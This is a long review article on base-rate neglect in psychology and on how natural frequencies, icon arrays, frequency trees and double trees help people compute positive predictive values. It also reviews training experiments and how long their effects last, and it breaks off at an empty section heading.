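# Teaching people to use base rates: frequency training, icon arrays and risk communication

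## Why base rates are ignored, and how counting people helps

A base rate is the share of a group that has some condition, before considering evidence about any particular member. In medicine it is also called prevalence. When people interpret a medical test or a DNA match, they tend to focus on the result and give the base rate too little weight. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to correct it, mostly by restating probabilities as counts of people. Some have also trained students to restate the probabilities themselves, or have drawn the counts as pictures for patients.

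In 1978 three researchers published the answers of 60 faculty members, staff and students at Harvard Medical School to a question about a medical test. A disease has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and 5% of people without it test positive. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if the doctor knows nothing about the person's symptoms? Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000), in *Communicating Statistical Information*, report that the most common answer was 95%, given by 27 of the 60. Only 11 gave the correct answer, 2%.

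Counting people shows where the 2% comes from. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and presumably tests positive, though the question omits this. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so about one in 51 people with a positive result has the disease. The answer 95% comes from subtracting 5% from 100%, which ignores the prevalence.

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition who test positive. Many papers give the specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. The Harvard question asked for the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity because both are calculated from the number of people who have the condition and test positive. For sensitivity, that number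 is divided by the number of people who have the condition, and for the predictive value, by the number who test positive.

The gap between a test's sensitivity and its positive predictive value depends on the base rate. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, in which a rapid coronavirus test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The test's positive predictive value is 2.0% if 5 in 10,000 people carry the virus, and 81.6% if 1,000 in 10,000 do.

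Medical training does not seem to protect people from the mistake. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems, all in percentages, to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine. Between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong, and many people were sure of their wrong answers. On a scale that weights each answer by confidence, from −4 (confident and wrong) to +4 (confident and right), the average was −0.73, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The sample is small, and the physicians came from only two hospitals, but the finding agrees with much older ones.

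### One problem, worked twice

The standard way to get the right answer is Bayes's rule, which combines the three given quantities:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

The top line is the chance that a person is ill and tests positive. The bottom line adds to this the chance that a person is healthy and tests positive, so it covers every positive result.

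Hoffrage and colleagues illustrate the problem with a screening test for bowel cancer. The base rate is 0.3%, the sensitivity 50% and the false-positive rate 3%. The proportion of people who have cancer and test positive is 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015, and the proportion who don't have it but test positive is 0.997 × 0.03 = 0.0299. By Bayes's rule, the probability that someone who tests positive has cancer is 0.0015 divided by the sum, 0.0314, which is a little under 5%. Few people can do this in their heads, and most of those who can won't see at a glance why the answer is so low.

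The same paper sets out a translation into counts, in four steps:

1. Choose a population and apply the base rate. Of 10,000 people, 30 have bowel cancer.
2. Apply the sensitivity to those 30. Half of them, 15, test positive.
3. Apply the false-positive rate to everyone else. Of the 9,970 people without cancer, about 300 test positive.
4. Compare the ill who test positive with all who test positive. That is 15 out of 15 + 300, or 15 out of 315, again about 5%.

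Counts like these are called natural frequencies. They come from one population, split step by step, so each count still reflects the base rate. The 15 is small because only 30 people had cancer to begin with. The idea goes back to *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), which describes an imaginary old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of the 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 and the 95, because those counts already reflect the base rate. The patient's chance of having the disease is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%.

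This is the sense in which counts make the problem simpler. With probabilities the solver must subtract the base rate from one, multiply twice, add and divide, all with fractions. With natural frequencies an addition and a division are enough, and the numbers are whole. (Someone who starts from percentages still has to multiply in order to get the counts, but does so one group at a time.)

Some counts leave out the base rate. Suppose someone reads in a leaflet that 50 in 100 people with bowel cancer test positive, as do 3 in 100 people without it. These are normalized frequencies, which rescale each group to the same total. A reader who treats them like the old physician's tallies will compare 50 with 3 and conclude that 50 of 53 positive results, or 94%, mean cancer. To take the base rate into account, the reader has to multiply, as in Bayes's rule. Percentages of a group ("50% of people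 with cancer test positive") also leave out the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested such percentages with 15 students who each solved 72 problems, half phrased as percentages of a group and half as the probability for a single person. Referring to groups of people did not help in itself. The students reasoned correctly in 60 of 540 answers with the group percentages and 66 of 540 with the single-person probabilities.

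### How much the counts help

In the main experiment of the 1995 paper, 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes's rule, worked through 15 problems and wrote down their reasoning. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as correct only if the number was exactly right and the notes showed a valid method. By this standard, students answered 16% of problems correctly when the information was given as probabilities and 46% when it was given as natural frequencies.

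The notes also show what the others did. In the probability version, 99 of 433 answers were at or near the sensitivity, and another 30 were the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Both methods leave out the base rate. But in 39 cases the student only multiplied the base rate by the sensitivity, which uses the base rate and ignores the false positives. "Base-rate neglect" is therefore a slightly loose name for these errors. With natural frequencies, answers at or near the sensitivity fell to 55 of 445.

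Natural frequencies help experts too. Hoffrage and colleagues report that 1 of 24 physicians solved the bowel-cancer problem when it was presented in probabilities, while 16 of 24 other physicians solved it in natural frequencies. They also gave 96 advanced medical students four realistic diagnostic tasks, two in each format, and varied which task came in which format. On every task, more students were right with natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports a later experiment in which medical students averaged 7% correct with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. The gain also appears outside medicine. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the share of correct answers rose from 19.7% to 38.8%.

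The legal experiment by Hoffrage and colleagues is the most striking because it measured a decision as well as an estimate. In Germany, 27 professionals who would soon qualify as judges and 127 advanced law students read two rape case files. In each file, the defendant's DNA matched DNA recovered from the victim, and there was little other evidence against him. An expert testified that one person in a million has the DNA profile, that the test is practically certain to detect a true match, and that laboratory errors produce false matches at a rate of about 0.003. That rate is about 3,000 times the frequency of the profile, so a false match is far more likely to come from a laboratory error than from coincidence.

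The share of professionals who worked out the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA rose from 13% with probabilities to 68% with natural frequencies. Among students, it rose from under 1% to 44%. Guilty verdicts fell from 45% to 32% among the professionals and from 55% to 33% among the students. Because the files contained so little other evidence, a more accurate reading of the match was a good reason for more doubt, though a lower conviction rate is not an improvement in itself.

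Pooled results are much less impressive than the 16 physicians in 24. For a conference paper, *When, why, and for whom are natural frequency formats most effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers. They found the expected benefit but noted that many people still fail. Their full meta-analysis appeared in 2017, and Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) start from its averages in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. On average, about 4% of people answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. That is a sixfold improvement, but it still leaves three people in four with the wrong answer. Pictures add to the effect.

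### Why most people still fail

One reason counts don't help more is that many people turn them back into probabilities. Weber and colleagues gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, two problems, one stated in probabilities and one in counts, and asked them to write down every calculation. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle pricks, and so do 190 of the 99,990 others, so 10 of the 200 people with fresh needle pricks are addicted. In 49% of the cases where students received counts, they converted them into probabilities before calculating. Across both problems, 9% of those who did so got the right answer, against 61% of those who stayed with the counts. Students converted probabilities into counts in only 18% of their solutions to problems stated in probabilities, and 53% of those solutions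 were correct.

Weber and colleagues attribute this to the Einstellung effect, in which the habit of solving problems one way keeps people from noticing an easier way. German schools teach probability calculations for years and hardly mention natural frequencies. The explanation is plausible, but the students chose their own method, so some of the gap between 9% and 61% may reflect differences between the students who chose each one. For example, a student who sees the structure of the problem has less reason to convert the numbers.

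The wording of the problems matters at least as much. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 British adults, using medical screening problems from earlier research. With the usual wording, between 1% and 4% of people solved the problems when they were given natural frequencies, hardly more than with probabilities. When the researchers stated which group each number referred to, shortened the sentences and made clear which numbers to add ("In addition to those 12 women, 799 women will also have a positive result"), between 10% and 28% answered correctly.

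Most people could do the arithmetic these problems require. In one of the experiments, 86.7% of people could calculate 12 out of (12 + 799), but only 10.0% solved the word problems that led to the same calculation. Johnson and Tubau, in *Structural mapping in statistical word problems*, attribute the difficulty to a change of group. The text states how many of the ill women test positive, but the reader has to work out what share of the women who test positive are ill. The question mentions this second group without giving its size, so the reader has to add the 12 and the 799 to get 811.

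Studies also disagree because they score answers differently. In the problem about a prenatal test for Down syndrome, an answer that merely repeats the base rate, 15 out of 10,000, is within two percentage points of the correct answer, 12 out of 811. Pighin et al. (2016) argue that an earlier study counted such answers as correct and so reported a benefit that did not exist. Sirota and colleagues accepted only exact answers, though they cite later work by McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer as opposing evidence.

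### The dispute over the cause

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the benefit both to simpler computation and to evolution. For most of their history, humans met events one at a time and could keep a running tally, as the old physician did, whereas percentages came into common use only in the 19th century. Bumblebees, ducks and rats all respond to changes in how often things happen. If minds evolved to work on tallies, failure with percentages is little evidence about whether people can reason in a Bayesian way, just as a pocket calculator that can't handle binary numbers may still multiply decimal ones correctly.

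Other psychologists, among them Girotto and Gonzalez, Sloman, and Barbey, think evolution has nothing to do with it. Their nested-sets account says that any format helps if it makes clear which group lies inside which, as with the 15 inside the 30 and the 30 inside the 10,000. Girotto and Gonzalez argued for this using problems that count chances instead of people. In the bowel-cancer problem, there would be 10,000 chances. The person has cancer in 30 of them, and the test is positive in 15 of those 30. The sum is just as easy as when people are counted.

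In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer draw a claim about mental processes from each position. People should process natural frequencies automatically if minds evolved to handle them, but should need deliberate analysis if they have to work out the sets. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) found among 342 college students that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. This seems to support the nested-sets account, though not decisively. Gary Brase, who favours the evolutionary account, replies that numerate people are just better at turning a written problem into a tally.

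Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review the exchange between Gigerenzer and Hoffrage and their critics in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. They report that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage object that the critics treat natural frequencies as the same as frequencies of any kind, and that the nesting of groups was part of their theory from the start. Gigerenzer (2011) makes a similar complaint about medical research in *What are natural frequencies?*. One review that year found that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while another article found them inferior for presenting the benefits and harms of treatment. Gigerenzer attributes the contradiction to the definitions rather than the data.

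The reply seems right about structure. A population that splits step by step is a set of nested groups, so the two camps largely agree on this point. They still disagree about the evolutionary claim, and word problems are a poor test of it because natural frequencies also make the calculation easier and the groups clearer.

Two results suggest that neither clear grouping nor easy arithmetic is enough by itself. When Sirota and colleagues put percentages into their improved wording, the text named every group clearly but the reader still had to multiply. Only 4.3% succeeded, compared with 22.7% when the same wording used natural frequencies. The Salzburg experiment included a short probability version that gave the chance of a positive test (10.3%) and the chance of having both cancer and a positive test (0.8%). Solving it takes a single division, one step fewer than the ordinary version in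 counts, but students got only 28% of such problems right, compared with 46% with the counts.

Fenwick and colleagues propose that researchers stop choosing between the camps. They suggest that people who solve these problems, including the few who succeed with plain probabilities, have acquired several tools: Bayes's rule, frequency trees (diagrams that split a population by condition and then by test result), the ability to recognise nested groups, and ways of reading a word problem. Natural frequencies would then help beginners use one good tool. As evidence, they cite an analysis by Woike and colleagues of more than 10,000 answers, in which six rules, including Bayes's rule, accounted for about 64% of the responses to problems in probabilities.

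So far this is mainly a research programme. Its central test, a close comparison of how experts and novices work through the same problems, has mostly yet to be done. The theory also allows for so many tools that it will be hard to refute until someone specifies who uses which tool and when. But it does shift attention from how information is presented to what people have learned. Hoffrage and colleagues had already drawn the practical conclusion in 2000 that the four steps can be taught, and that people who have learned them can produce the counts themselves.

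## The 2001 training experiments of Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer

In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested whether students could be taught to turn probabilities into natural frequencies. They ran three experiments in which a computer program did the teaching. The later tests stated every problem in probabilities, so the students had to produce the counts themselves. Earlier attempts to teach Bayesian reasoning, many of which relied on corrective feedback, had achieved little.

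### Earlier attempts at teaching

*Effect of feedback on base-rate utilization* (1988) reports an experiment in which 59 undergraduates worked on engineers-and-lawyers problems. In these problems, people read a description of someone drawn from a group with a known mix of the two professions and estimate the chance that the person is, say, an engineer. Some students received feedback during training, others trained without it, and a control group had no training. Feedback brought estimates on the first problem closer to Bayes's rule but made no difference on a second problem. When thinking aloud about the second problem, students who had received feedback mentioned base rates more often than the control group, so they seem to have learned that base rates matter but not how to use them. In later experiments, reported in *Use of base rates and case cue information in making likelihood estimates*,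 Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and Van Borst found that many rounds of feedback made estimates more accurate, but the effect did not last.

General lessons in statistics had mixed results. Fong, Lurigio and Stalans (1990), in *Improving Probation Decisions Through Statistical Training*, taught new probation officers that large samples are more reliable than small ones (the law of large numbers). The officers then predicted reoffending in ten realistic cases. Training increased their use of base rates, but only in high-risk cases.

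At least one early attempt succeeded. In *Subjective Sampling Distributions and Conservatism* (1968), people saw samples from two populations and learned what kinds of samples each tends to produce, and their judgments moved closer to Bayes's rule. However, that experiment dealt with the opposite error, in which people change their minds too little when they see new evidence.

*Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems* (Lichtenstein and MacGregor, 1984), which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer do not cite, is a closer forerunner. Lichtenstein and MacGregor gave college students two problems and offered help only with the first. One problem was about a factory where 15% of light bulbs are defective and a scanner correctly identifies 80% of good bulbs and 80% of defective ones. A bulb that the scanner marks as defective has a 41% chance of being defective. The other problem was about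 a screening test for dyslexia.

One group of 76 students worked through a 13-step sheet that started with 1,000 imaginary bulbs or children, used a table with four boxes and ended with a division, but did not explain why the steps worked. With the sheet, 38% came within ten percentage points of the correct answer. On the next problem, without it, 3% did, and about half gave the accuracy of the scanner or the test as their answer. Another 102 students read a six-page tutorial that used the same kind of table and explained each step. In this group, 42% were about right on the first problem and 31% on the second, compared with 9% in a control group.

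Both groups worked with counts, so filling in counts was evidently not enough for people to learn. The explanation seems to have made the difference. But participants got the second problem in the same session, after two unrelated tasks, so the 31% doesn't show how long the lesson would last.

The students' mistakes also show the limits of a short written lesson. Lichtenstein and MacGregor found that 38% of the tutorial group put numbers in the wrong boxes. Among those who worked without calculators, 43% made at least one arithmetic error. The tutorial offered no feedback and no practice beyond the problem itself, so nobody caught these errors as they happened, as a computer program could.

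### How the tutorials worked

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two approaches. In rule training, people learned to insert probabilities into Bayes's rule. In representation training, they learned to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies by filling in a grid or a tree.

One of the training problems concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At a clinic, 10% of patients have sepsis. Certain symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. The task is to find the chance that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis. The symptoms are equivalent to a positive test result in other problems.

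The rule-training program displayed Bayes's rule with empty slots. The student had to find the three percentages in the text, work out the fourth number (the 90% without sepsis) and put each in its place:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ [(0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.10)] = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 = 47%

In the frequency-grid version, the student saw 100 squares, each standing for one patient. Researchers who study patient information call such a picture an icon array. The student shaded 10 squares for the patients with sepsis, then marked the squares for patients with symptoms, which were 8 of the 10 shaded squares and 9 of the other 90. Of the 17 marked squares, 8 were shaded, so the answer was 8 out of 17, again 47%.

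The frequency-tree version showed the same numbers in a different layout. The student wrote 100 at the top of the tree and split it into 10 patients with sepsis and 90 without. The student then split the 10 into 8 with symptoms and 2 without, and the 90 into 9 with symptoms and 81 without. To get the answer, the student added the 8 and the 9 from the bottom row and divided 8 by the sum.

Each tutorial began with two problems in which the program guided the student through every step. The student then worked on more problems with feedback at each step, so a wrong number in a slot or node did not carry over into the rest of the solution. The whole training took one to two hours.

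Sedlmeier (2002), in *Improving Statistical Reasoning by Using the Right Representational Format*, credits the program's success to the format of the numbers and to learning by doing. The students who learned the formula also learned by doing, so practice can't explain why other groups outperformed them, though it may help explain why even rule training worked fairly well at first.

### Chicago and Berlin

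Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer counted an answer as correct if it was within five percentage points of the right one. They summarised each group by its median, the score that half the group reached or exceeded.

In Study 1a, at the University of Chicago, the median participant solved 60% of problems correctly after rule training, compared with 75% and 90% after the two kinds of frequency training. Five weeks later, the median in the rule-training group had dropped to 20%, while the frequency groups had kept their gains.

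The five-week result is weaker than it looks because only 5 to 10 people were left in each group by then. With so few people, one more or one fewer returning student could have changed a group's median substantially. The students who came back may also have differed from those who didn't. Study 1a also had an untrained comparison group, but with only five people.

Study 1b, in Berlin, avoided the dropout problem. All 56 participants, 28 given rule training and 28 given frequency training, stayed to the end. Right after training, the median was 64% in the rule group and 86% in the frequency group, a gap similar to the one in Chicago.

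Results five weeks after training depended on whether participants could earn a bonus. Among those who could not, the median was 14% after rule training and 86% after frequency training. Among those who could, the rule-training group did not decline, but some of its members had looked up the formula.

The bonus result shows that rule training left people with something useful, since they knew that a formula existed and could apply it once they had found it. A doctor at work can look things up too. But a score that depends on a reference book does not measure how much people remember from training. The comparison without a bonus is a better measure of that, although it includes only part of each group of 28, and those people had little reason to try hard. Perhaps some of the rule-trained people could have worked out the formula with more effort, but the frequency group had no more reason to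 try and still got 86%.

A plausible explanation is that the frequency methods are easier to rebuild from memory. People who forget what the tree looked like can start again by imagining 100 patients, while those who forget which number goes where in Bayes's rule have little to help them reconstruct it.

### The probability tree

The Chicago and Berlin results do not show which part of the frequency training helped. Students who learned with a grid or a tree had a picture to work with, unlike those who learned the formula. The lasting benefit might therefore have come entirely from the picture rather than the counts.

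Study 2, in Munich, added a probability tree to separate the effect of pictures from the effect of counts. This tree has the same branches as the frequency tree but shows probabilities instead of counts. In the sepsis problem, it starts with 1, which splits into 0.10 and 0.90. The 0.10 then splits into 0.08 and 0.02, and the 0.90 into 0.09 and 0.81. Students then divide 0.08 by the sum of 0.08 and 0.09. If pictures mattered, students trained with this tree should have done as well as those trained with the frequency tree, and if counts mattered, they should have done worse.

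Success rates differed little right after training. Sedlmeier's *Technology for Developing Statistical Thinking* puts them at about 95% for the frequency tree and 85% for the probability tree. After 15 weeks, the median was 100% for the frequency tree, 57% for the probability tree and 50% for the formula. The probability tree had lost most of its advantage over the formula, although it had the same branches as the frequency tree.

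The difference at 15 weeks is the strongest evidence in the paper that the counts themselves matter. Both trees show equally clearly which group lies inside which, so clear grouping cannot be the whole reason for the difference. The result doesn't establish the evolutionary account of why natural frequencies help either. "Eight of these 17 patients" is easier to picture than 0.08 divided by 0.17, and that alone might make the method easier to remember. Sedlmeier also allows for an explanation based on learning, in which experts develop a feel for probabilities through years of use and beginners have only their experience with counts.

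*How to train your Bayesian* argues that training works because people learn to represent the structure of the problem and carry this over to new problems, not because they learn to change the format of the numbers. That would fit the good results right after training with either tree. It fits less well with the gap 15 weeks later, unless counts also make the structure easier to remember.

Some later summaries overstate the decline in performance after training with probabilities. In his 2002 paper, Sedlmeier describes the effect of formula training as almost completely gone after a week, yet in Munich the formula group still solved half the problems after 15 weeks. In his later paper, he says the probability-tree group fell by about 40 percentage points, but the medians fell from 86% to 57%, which is 29 points. Even 50% is far above the success rate he gives for untrained people, which is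 under 10%.

The three experiments also differ in how fast the effect of rule training faded. After five weeks, the median had fallen to 20% in Chicago and 14% in the Berlin group without a bonus, but in Munich it was 50% after 15 weeks. The frequency groups did better in each experiment, and Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, also found that a formula group did worse after four weeks. The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction.

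### Transfer, and what the tests left out

The methods hardly differed in transfer, which is success on problems that did not appear in the training. People in every group, including those who learned Bayes's rule, did almost as well on new problems as on those they had practised. The frequency methods were better in that people gained more at first and kept more of what they gained.

However, the new problems all had the same textbook form. Each gave a base rate and two percentages for a test or symptom, then asked for the chance that the condition was present. Students had to recognise the three numbers in a new story, but they didn't have to decide whether the method applied. Two of the problems also appeared in every test, so students may have got better at those through repetition. Only Study 1a had an untrained group that could have revealed this effect, and its five members were too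 few to measure it.

The scoring was also generous. When a condition is rare, as in the Down syndrome problem, an answer that merely repeats the base rate can fall within the margin of five percentage points and count as correct. The margin is less of a concern on the sepsis problem, where copying a number from the text doesn't give an answer near 47%. Lichtenstein and MacGregor's results show roughly how much a margin can matter. On the second problem, 31% of the tutorial group came within ten percentage points of the answer, but only 23% had it right to two decimal places. A loose criterion raises everyone's scores, so it is more reason to doubt the high percentages than the differences between groups.

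A median of 100% means that at least half the group solved every problem, but it doesn't show how the others did. A teacher would also want to know about the students who learned little.

People who learn a method also need to learn when to use it. Lichtenstein and MacGregor describe earlier experiments in which Fischhoff and colleagues drew people's attention to the base rate, for example by giving them the same problem with base rates of 2%, 98% and 15%. This improved their estimates. But the same prompts changed estimates just as much on similar-looking problems where people should have ignored the supposed base rate, and made those estimates worse. The 2001 tests included no problems of this second kind, so they can't show whether students who had just learned to use a tree would also use it where they shouldn't.

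Counts also don't help with every statistical question. Sedlmeier gives the example of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. The question is which hospital will have more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the smaller one, because percentages vary more in small samples. Only about a third of people get this right, although the problem is already about things people can count, babies and days.

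Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer did not study what their participants did outside the laboratory. In the test problems, someone else had already picked out the relevant percentages and asked the right question. A doctor with a positive result has to notice that the base rate matters and then find it. Lichtenstein and MacGregor had warned in 1984 that people trained on written problems might not recognise a base-rate problem elsewhere.

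## How much training lasts in later trials

After the small experiments of 2001, researchers in several trials taught larger groups, some in ordinary classes, and retested them between one week and two months later. Participants kept most of their gain in some trials and lost most of it in others.

One result in favour of frequency training comes from a one-hour class for medical students. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage (2002), in *Teaching bayesian reasoning*, taught some students to translate probabilities into natural frequencies and others to insert the probabilities into Bayes's rule. According to the review by Fenwick and colleagues, almost nobody succeeded before the class (0.9% of the frequency group and 3% of the formula group). Two months later, 47% of the frequency group and 16% of the formula group could solve problems stated in probabilities.

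Ruscio used a mammogram problem to teach 113 students one of four methods: Bayes's rule, a frequency grid, a frequency tree or a 2 × 2 table. The table has four boxes, for people with and without the condition who test positive or negative. All four groups did equally well on new problems right after the lesson. Four weeks later, the formula group solved fewer problems than any other group and understood the reasoning less well. It seems to have learned as much as the others and then forgotten more. In Chicago and Berlin, the formula groups were already behind on the first day, so they may have had less to remember.

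### A steep drop in four weeks

Both of these trials compared counts with a formula. A method can do better in that comparison and its effect can still fade badly, as a randomised trial in Hamburg showed. In *Explaining computation of predictive values* (2004), Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues gave 184 students without statistical training a written tutorial to work through alone. The tutorial used a frequency tree for 94 students and a 2 × 2 table for the other 90. Each student then calculated five positive predictive values.

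The two diagrams worked equally well. In the training session, 59% of the tree group and 58% of the table group solved four or five of the problems. Four weeks later, with five new problems and no tutorial, the shares were 26% and 27% among students who returned, and about 70% of them solved one problem or none. Almost a fifth of the students did not return. Counting them as failures, as in the trial's main analysis, lowers the shares to 20% and 22%.

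Students had the instructions in front of them in the first session, so the 59% partly reflects how well they could follow directions, and not all of this drop is forgetting. Lichtenstein and MacGregor's step-by-step sheet had likewise helped people only while they had it.

The follow-up scores are still poor, given that the problems already stated the numbers as frequencies and students didn't have to convert them. Students who returned solved 26% of the problems with the tree and 31% with the table, while untrained people average about 24% with natural frequencies. The problems and scoring differ between studies, but the comparison suggests that little of the training lasted.

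The worksheets show that at the follow-up the students could usually still fill in the diagram but often no longer knew which two numbers to take from it. They put the right numbers into the diagram in 63% of cases with the tree and 70% with the table, but used the right calculation in only 21% and 22%. Many divided the number of ill people by the number of positive results. Others divided the number of ill people who tested positive by the number of all ill people, which gives the sensitivity. The tree in this trial had no labels, and Steckelberg and colleagues acknowledge that a labelled one might have worked better.

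### The double tree

A double tree makes that last step easier to see. One problem in a later German trial is about software that scans faces for football fans banned from the stadium. Of the people scanned, 0.5% are banned fans. The software flags 80% of banned fans and 1% of everyone else. What is the chance that someone it flags is a banned fan?

The upper half of a double tree is an ordinary frequency tree. It starts with, say, 100,000 people and splits them into 500 banned fans and 99,500 others. The software flags 400 of the banned fans and misses 100, and it flags 995 of the others and doesn't flag 98,505. The lower half regroups these four groups by whether the software flagged them. The 400 and the 995 lead down to a node for the 1,395 people it flagged, and the 100 and the 98,505 lead to a node for the 98,605 it didn't. Both nodes lead to the same 100,000 people at the bottom.

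The answer is 400 out of 1,395, or 29%. The double tree shows 1,395 in its own node, but in an ordinary tree the student has to realise that they need to add two numbers from different branches to get it.

Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, tested the double tree with 255 law students and 260 medical students, randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups took a computer course that lasted 32 minutes on average, including about ten minutes on an exercise with feedback. One course taught the double tree with counts, another taught counts without a diagram, and a third taught the probability tree, as German schools do. The fourth taught the unit square, which is divided first by base rate and then by test result, so that each area is proportional to the number of people it represents. The fifth group took no course.

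The trial avoided several weaknesses of the earlier ones. Every problem gave probabilities and no diagram, so students had to translate these themselves. An answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point, so none of the familiar errors could be marked correct. Students received about $75 only if they attended every session, and all 515 did.

The table gives the share of correct answers right after the course and about eight weeks later, and the share of students whose notes contained the diagram they had learned. The shares of correct answers are statistical model estimates for students of average mathematical achievement. The estimate before the course was 15% for everyone.

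| Course | Correct after the course | Correct at eight weeks | Drew the diagram after the course | Drew it at eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 72% | 57% | 79% | 50% |
| Probability tree | 58% | 38% | 86% | 78% |
| Counts without a diagram | 56% | 34% | – | – |
| Unit square with counts | 54% | 33% | 58% | 22% |
| No course | 26% | 25% | – | – |

The group that took no course improved by about ten points, probably through practice and because two questions appeared in all three tests. The fairest way to measure a course is therefore by its lead over this group. The lead of the double-tree course fell from 46 points to 32, so about 70% of it remained. The lead of the course that taught counts without a diagram fell from 30 points to 9.

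Most students still drew the probability tree after eight weeks, but their scores had fallen by 20 points. Steib and colleagues conclude that the diagram is easy to remember because students know it from school, but that it doesn't help much once drawn. Fewer students drew the double tree, yet that group gave far more correct answers.

This agrees with the Munich experiment, where the effects of training also lasted longer with a tree of counts than with a tree of probabilities. But counts without a diagram did no better than the probability tree, so counts alone don't explain the double tree's success. The trial also can't show how much the lower half of the double tree contributes, because no group learned an ordinary frequency tree.

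The unit square also combined counts with a picture, and Steib and colleagues had expected it to beat the simpler courses. They suspect it is too hard to draw. With a base rate of 0.5%, the strip for banned fans in a square ten centimetres wide would be half a millimetre across. The course also had students draw the square from the probabilities before working out any counts. An earlier course on paper, which introduced the counts sooner and used higher base rates, had raised scores from about 10% to between 80% and 90%.

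Two further findings suggest that students learned more than a fixed procedure. They did about as well on questions about the chance that someone with a negative result is healthy, although no course had explained that calculation. Right after the course, the mistake of giving the sensitivity as the answer had also declined more in the three groups with a diagram than in the group that learned counts alone.

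### Who gains most

Steib and colleagues used students' final school mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 15, to see who learned most. The medical students averaged 12.7 and the law students 9.7, which explains much of the medical students' clear lead in the tests. In most courses, students with better grades gained more, so the training widened the gap between strong and weak students.

Right after the course, the double tree was the exception in that students with low grades gained about as much from it as students with high grades. Steib and colleagues recommend it as suitable for every level. At eight weeks, however, the model's estimated gain from the double tree was about nine points higher for a student whose grade was one standard deviation (roughly three grade points) above average than for an average student, so weaker students seem to have retained less of the method.

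Students' prior knowledge also matters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, randomly assigned medical students in South Korea to learn either the tree or the formula. Fenwick and colleagues report that both groups reached about 86% correct after training and kept a meaningful part of the gain. Students who had never studied such problems gained more from the tree. Those who already knew the formula often did at least as well with more formula training.

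This fits Weber and colleagues' finding that people stick with the method they know, even when an easier one is available. It may also help explain why teaching the formula worked so poorly in Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage's class, where hardly anyone could solve the problems beforehand. A medical school that already teaches Bayes's rule well has less to gain from switching.

### Doubts about the counts themselves

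*How to train your Bayesian* describes a more direct challenge, in which two groups used diagrams to learn how the sets of people in a problem nest inside one another. One group also learned to restate the problem in frequencies, while the other kept to probabilities. Fenwick and colleagues reported scores of 64% to 74% right after training and about 55% a week later, with no reliable difference between the groups. The data were five times as likely if the two kinds of training were equally effective as if they differed.

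This is moderate evidence that learners don't need frequencies for the training to last a week. But a week may be too short to tell, given the gap between the two Munich trees at 15 weeks.

Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, raise a different doubt, that some of the apparent effect of training may be only practice. They gave 256 British adults four problems about an invented disease, then six more a day later. One group just solved the six. A second saw the key numbers in colour and bold type and learned after each answer whether it was right. A third received the same feedback and also watched a 32-second animation that sorted icons for 100 people by disease and test result.

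All three groups improved, and neither the highlighting nor the animation had a consistent advantage. Among people who estimated positive predictive values, the scores of those who only practised rose from 35% correct to 60%, and were 59% after 8 to 10 days. The scores of those who saw the animation rose from 49% to 71%, then fell to 66%.

These results are weak evidence against the courses of Steib and colleagues or of Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, because the problems were already in natural frequencies and nobody taught the participants a method. Participants were told whether an answer was right, but not why. The tests also reused the same numbers, and the four correct answers were the same even when people switched to the predictive value they had not practised, so some may have remembered an answer rather than how to find it. The trial is better evidence about animations and highlighting,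 which many designers of health information would expect to help. It also gives reason for caution about any study that tests people twice and has no untrained group.

### Training combined with a better format

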